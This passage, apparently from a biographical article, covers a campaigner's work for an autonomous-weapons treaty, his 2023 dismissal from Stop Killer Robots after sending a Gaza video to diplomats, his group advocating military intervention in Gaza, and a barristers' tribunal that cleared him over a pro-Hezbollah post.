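Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, objects to what he calls a "ban or bust" mentality in the debate, the view that a binding treaty is the only worthwhile result. He reports from research with a colleague that policymakers are weighing many options, including political commitments and guidance on how existing law applies. Some see non-binding steps as a way to influence behaviour and build the shared understanding that a later treaty would need. He argues that states may agree on more than they realise, but admits that a more open debate could also reveal deeper disagreement.

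Noor's rule would leave many autonomous weapons legal, so "ban or bust" oversimplifies it. But the criticism does apply to his tactics. He dismissed the 2023 US declaration as a step backwards and urged the US to join the states calling for a treaty, although even a weak declaration might have been a first step.

His March 2022 article contains a partial answer. He had already noticed considerable overlap between the written proposals, including on the need for limits on time, area and targets. The disagreement was over legal force, with the US and its partners proposing non-binding principles and others wanting a treaty. If he was right, more discussion of the content would not settle the main dispute. Blanchard gives no example of a voluntary commitment that has changed how a state uses these weapons. The case for accepting one is still reasonable if the alternative is no agreement at all,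 but weaker if states would use it as an excuse to go no further.

### The 2023 forecast

In the June 2023 interview, Noor said that 91 states were calling for a binding instrument and that the number rose every year. He also said that negotiations were inevitable and would start soon. He had made a similar forecast in March 2022, when he described a growing sense that a process outside the CCW was "now inevitable".

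Support for a treaty grew, as he had predicted. Stop Killer Robots counted a rise from 90 to 117 states during the period covered by its 2023 annual report, and more than 120 states in May 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The coalition counted 98 supporters at the November 2026 review conference, but support probably had not fallen, because only the CCW's 128 members could take part in the conference's decision.

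Noor's forecast that negotiations would begin soon was wrong, at least about the timing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the November conference set no mandate for a treaty. Noor knew that a few states could block progress in Geneva, and he was counting on the treaty's supporters to open negotiations elsewhere, which they have not yet done. He may also have sounded more confident than he was, because part of his job was to build momentum, and telling hesitant governments that negotiations were inevitable was one way to do that.

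## Dismissal in 2023 and the disciplinary case that followed

In October 2023, while Stop Killer Robots was gathering votes for Austria's resolution, Noor posted a video about the war in Gaza and sent it to some of the diplomats he lobbied. The coalition gave him notice thirteen days later. He says it punished him for speaking about Gaza, which the coalition denies.

### From the video to the appeal

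Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and Israel began bombing Gaza. Noor spent the following week at the UN in New York. He later told Jaay that "I condemn Hamas" was the only thing to say in the room. In the letter to coalition members that Poulson published, Noor wrote that he decided on 13 October to speak out, after learning that Gaza had lost its supply of food, water, gas and electricity. He recorded an appeal outside the UN, urging people to speak out against ethnic cleansing, occupation and apartheid, and posted it on his personal Twitter account on Saturday 14 October.

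He then shared the post over WhatsApp with what he called "a limited number of friends and colleagues", including diplomats he had met as the coalition's lobbyist. Poulson thought the dispute might mainly be about Noor's use of his WhatsApp group from the Costa Rica event. Noor regarded the message as personal because it gave his own view from his own account. But the diplomats knew him through his job, and he had spent that week asking governments to vote for the resolution, so they could easily have connected the message with Stop Killer Robots.

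On 18 October the coalition sent Noor an email that, according to a timeline he later published, began by stating that Richard Moyes, the coordinator, had become aware of the message to diplomats. Noor adds in his letter that Moyes notified him of an intention to end his contract and advised him to stop all advocacy work, but he gives no date. If the 18 October email contained that warning, Moyes had largely made up his mind within four days of the video.

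Noor received formal notice on Friday 27 October that his employment would end on 31 January 2024. The stated reason was "undertaking personal communications to key organisational stakeholders on a sensitive political issue". By Noor's account, the notice also said his messages were incompatible with representing the coalition to governments, and acknowledged that he had acted for a cause he cared about deeply. He could appeal. The coalition immediately closed his work email account and removed his profile from its website.

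On the morning of Monday 30 October, Moyes told members by email that Noor "has left the campaign staff team". He thanked Noor for his work and did not mention a dismissal. Noor replied that evening from a private address that he had not resigned and that his employment had three months left. He said he had meant to keep the matter internal until he learned that Moyes's message had also gone to government representatives. Noor no longer worked with the team, as Moyes said, but most readers would have assumed that he had chosen to leave.

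Noor published his grounds of appeal on his website on 8 November. They referred to 27 exhibits, which he had given to the coalition's steering committee. He asked for four remedies, including a public admission of wrongdoing by Moyes and the committee, and a transparent investigation into whether the coalition's relationship with Austria had influenced the decision. Neither side appears to have published the outcome of the appeal.

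### Two accounts of the reason

After Poulson's article appeared, the coalition said on Twitter that it had dismissed no one "for expressing their views on the Israel/Palestine conflict". Poulson thought this looked like misdirection, given the wording of the notice. But the denial and the notice are compatible if the coalition objected to Noor's use of his work contacts and would have tolerated the video on his own account. One campaigner defended the dismissal on the members' mailing list, implying that Noor had misused "the employer's database and contacts".

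The subject of the messages must still have mattered, because the notice called it sensitive and political. Noor would presumably have kept his job if he had sent the same diplomats a video on an uncontroversial subject. He pointed out that the coalition's new code of conduct protected the right of staff to express political views. That defends the tweet better than his decision to send it to officials he was lobbying for his employer. A coalition that depends on governments with differing politics can reasonably ask its lobbyist to keep his other causes out of those relationships. Even so, dismissal seems severe for one set of messages unless Moyes had warned him before, and nothing Poulson published mentions an earlier warning.

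Noor's suspicion about Austria rests on circumstantial evidence. Austria had introduced the resolution and donated to Article 36, Moyes's organisation. Of the five countries with diplomats in the WhatsApp group, only Austria voted against a General Assembly call for a ceasefire in Gaza. These facts suggest a possible motive, but the ceasefire vote took place on 27 October, nine days after the coalition's first email, so it cannot have started the process. Moyes may, however, have already known Austria's position.

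Poulson's article contains no complaint from an Austrian official and no message in which Moyes linked Austria to the dismissal. With a vote approaching, the coalition had reason to avoid upsetting any government, not only Austria's. In March 2023, Moyes had recommended to campaigners working papers on autonomous weapons by both Austria and Palestine, which is slight evidence against the idea that he simply took Austria's side.

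In another disagreement, this one over Gaza, Noor had sent Moyes pointed criticism of a statement on the humanitarian crisis that the coalition drafted and then dropped. Several members of the steering committee worked for organisations that had publicly condemned Israel's attacks on civilians, so they probably did not object to Noor's opinion itself, though they may still have disliked how he spread it.

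Most of what is known about the coalition's reasons comes through Noor. The exhibits were not public when Poulson reported the story, so readers had only Noor's description of the 18 October email and his quotations from the notice. Steering committee members refused to comment. Poulson disclosed that his own organisation, Tech Inquiry, had belonged to the coalition.

### Protect Palestine

Noor later founded Protect Palestine, a group that calls on states to use military force against the Israeli army. He told Jaay it had become obvious to him that "every judicial and diplomatic mechanism is futile" in stopping Israel. The group also supports a single state in place of Israel and the Palestinian territories.

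Protect Palestine's *The Case for a Military Intervention to Stop the Gaza Genocide* (2025) asks willing states to form a coalition and send a force immediately. The force would open Gaza's land and sea borders to aid, impose a no-fly zone over the territory and blockade Israeli ports to stop weapons shipments. It would also disarm the military infrastructure Israel uses to attack civilians, and make Israel withdraw from all Palestinian territory. Israel denies committing genocide.

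The legal argument starts from the Genocide Convention, which obliges states to prevent genocide as well as punish it. In a 2007 judgment on Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide arises once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk. Protect Palestine adds the "responsibility to protect", a principle that UN members adopted in 2005 for cases where a government manifestly fails to protect people from mass atrocities. It also cites interventions without UN approval, including NATO's in Kosovo in 1999, and argues that the State of Palestine could invite a force in.

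A duty to prevent genocide does not determine which means of preventing it are lawful. The 2005 agreement provides for collective force through the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and lawyers still dispute whether Kosovo set a valid precedent. Protect Palestine proposes to avoid the veto by going to the General Assembly, which can recommend military action under a 1950 resolution known as "Uniting for Peace" when the Council is deadlocked. Noor had favoured the same body for addressing autonomous weapons, for much the same reason. The group acknowledges that such a recommendation would not be binding.

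The group did not want states to wait even for that. "States with political will must act now," it said, according to *The Case for Military Intervention to Stop the Gaza Genocide*, the Institute for Public Accuracy's notice for an online panel that Noor was to moderate. The speakers included Richard Falk, a former UN investigator of human rights in the Palestinian territories. Noor warned that France and Saudi Arabia would turn the demand for intervention into a "stabilisation force" that would keep the occupation in place.

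### The posts about Hezbollah

The disciplinary case concerned a post Noor wrote on X, formerly Twitter, in June 2024, while he was in Jordan. Hezbollah, an armed group and political party in Lebanon, was then exchanging fire with the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). According to Rose (2026), in *Barrister cleared of misconduct for pro-Hezbollah tweet*, Noor began by citing his 14 years in human rights law and peace building. He then said that Hezbollah was justified, "both legally and morally", in using military force to destroy the IDF, and added "I wish them every success". Rose reports that more than 750,000 people viewed the post.

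About fourteen and a half hours later, Noor published a much longer post explaining why he thought Hezbollah had a "legal and moral right" to target the IDF, starting with a UN commission's evidence of Israeli war crimes. He wrote that he supported the specific act of destroying the IDF and that this "should not be equated with support for Hezbollah as an entity". Jaay quotes only this post, which makes the case look like a dispute over legal analysis, but the tribunal concentrated on the first post, which contained no analysis.

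UK Lawyers for Israel complained about Noor to the barristers' regulator, the BSB, in October 2024. Jaay reports that the group accused him of expressing support for a terrorist organisation. The UK bans Hezbollah under the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes some forms of support for a banned group a crime. UK Lawyers for Israel was founded in 2011 and describes its mission as countering both the movement to boycott Israel and the country's "delegitimisation", according to ELSC, an opponent that has filed a complaint against the group's director.

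The BSB charged Noor with bringing the profession into disrepute over his alleged support for Hezbollah. This was a professional disciplinary case, although Jaay writes of "charges under the UK Terrorism Act". The tribunal could restrict his right to practise or fine him, but it could not convict or imprison him. Noor said that the police had not investigated him and that he faced no criminal charge.

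He named suspension and heavy fines as the likely penalties. Jaay also mentioned the risk of being struck off. That risk was probably remote, because Noor went before a three-person panel, and the two disbarments BTAS lists between August and November 2026 were both by five-person panels.

### Preparing the defence

Noor treated the case as a political campaign as well as a legal defence. He instructed his barrister, Franck Magennis, to conduct it in a way that did "maximum damage" to Zionism, and he told Jaay that victory would mean raising awareness of Zionism. He sought £15,000 through an online appeal and raised £27,892 from 770 pledges. By Noor's count, 575 people wrote to the BSB asking it to drop the case. The Islamic Human Rights Commission, a campaign group, raised Noor's case with the UN, but the UN intervention that IHRC (2026) welcomed was on behalf of another lawyer, the solicitor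 Fahad Ansari.

His lawyers argued that the BSB could not bring civil proceedings under the Terrorism Act. They also relied on Ralph Wilde, a specialist in international law who, according to Jaay, concluded that the post complied with international law. Maung Zarni, a genocide scholar and activist, wrote a second expert report. Zarni had also been announced as a speaker on the Protect Palestine panel, so the BSB could fairly have questioned his independence.

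The tribunal had listed the hearing for 20 and 21 January 2026. After what Noor called repeated delays, it took place on 14 and 15 September.

### The tribunal's reasoning

The panel, chaired by Zoe O'Sullivan KC, first had to decide what the original post meant. Noor argued that he had endorsed only Hezbollah's aims or the outcome it sought. The panel disagreed, finding that an ordinary reasonable reader would take the post as support for Hezbollah itself, "the very entity which is to carry out the action". It thought his later clarification showed that he had understood this.

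He won because his post was not judged serious enough to be professional misconduct. According to Rose's account of the decision, political speech is misconduct only if it is "seriously" offensive or discreditable. The BSB accepted that merely saying Hezbollah had a legal right to use force to destroy the IDF would not be serious enough. It argued that Noor's post was serious enough because he called the force morally justified and wished Hezbollah success.

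The panel accepted that the post had undoubtedly offended some readers, but said that others would have agreed with it. It gave weight to the timing, because people were then debating the IDF's conduct in Gaza and Lebanon and whether armed resistance to it was lawful. It called the decision "finely balanced" and concluded that the post fell short of the threshold. BTAS lists the result as final, meaning that the time to appeal has passed or any appeal has ended.

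On 9 November 2026, Noor announced a "victory for anti-Zionist advocacy". He wrote that UK Lawyers for Israel had tried to have a barrister punished "for stating a legal position it disliked", and that asserting a legal right to fight the IDF is not support for terrorism. That may describe the complainant's motive, but it poorly describes what the tribunal had to decide. The BSB had already conceded that he could state the legal position, so the dispute was over the rest of the post, which the panel found did express support for a banned group. Another barrister who posted something similar when there was less public debate could not safely rely on the result.

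While giving evidence at the hearing, Noor retracted a suggestion from an earlier statement that the BSB was acting as "an enforcer of Zionist demands". He was more careful in his November announcement, where he accused UK Lawyers for Israel of trying to punish him and warned regulators not to let lobby groups use them. However, the title of the fundraising page carrying the announcement still includes the words "Stop Zionist Control over UK Regulators".

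He also told the panel that he no longer believed military action by Hezbollah "or anyone else" was the way to stop the genocide, and that he wanted only an end to violence on all sides. He may well have changed his mind in the fifteen months since Protect Palestine's report, though a barrister defending himself against a misconduct charge also had reason to sound moderate. He can consistently believe that Hezbollah has a legal right to fight and that fighting will not help. His evidence is much harder to reconcile with the purpose of Protect Palestine. In November 2026, Rose still described it as a campaign for military intervention, with Noor as its founder and co-ordinator.
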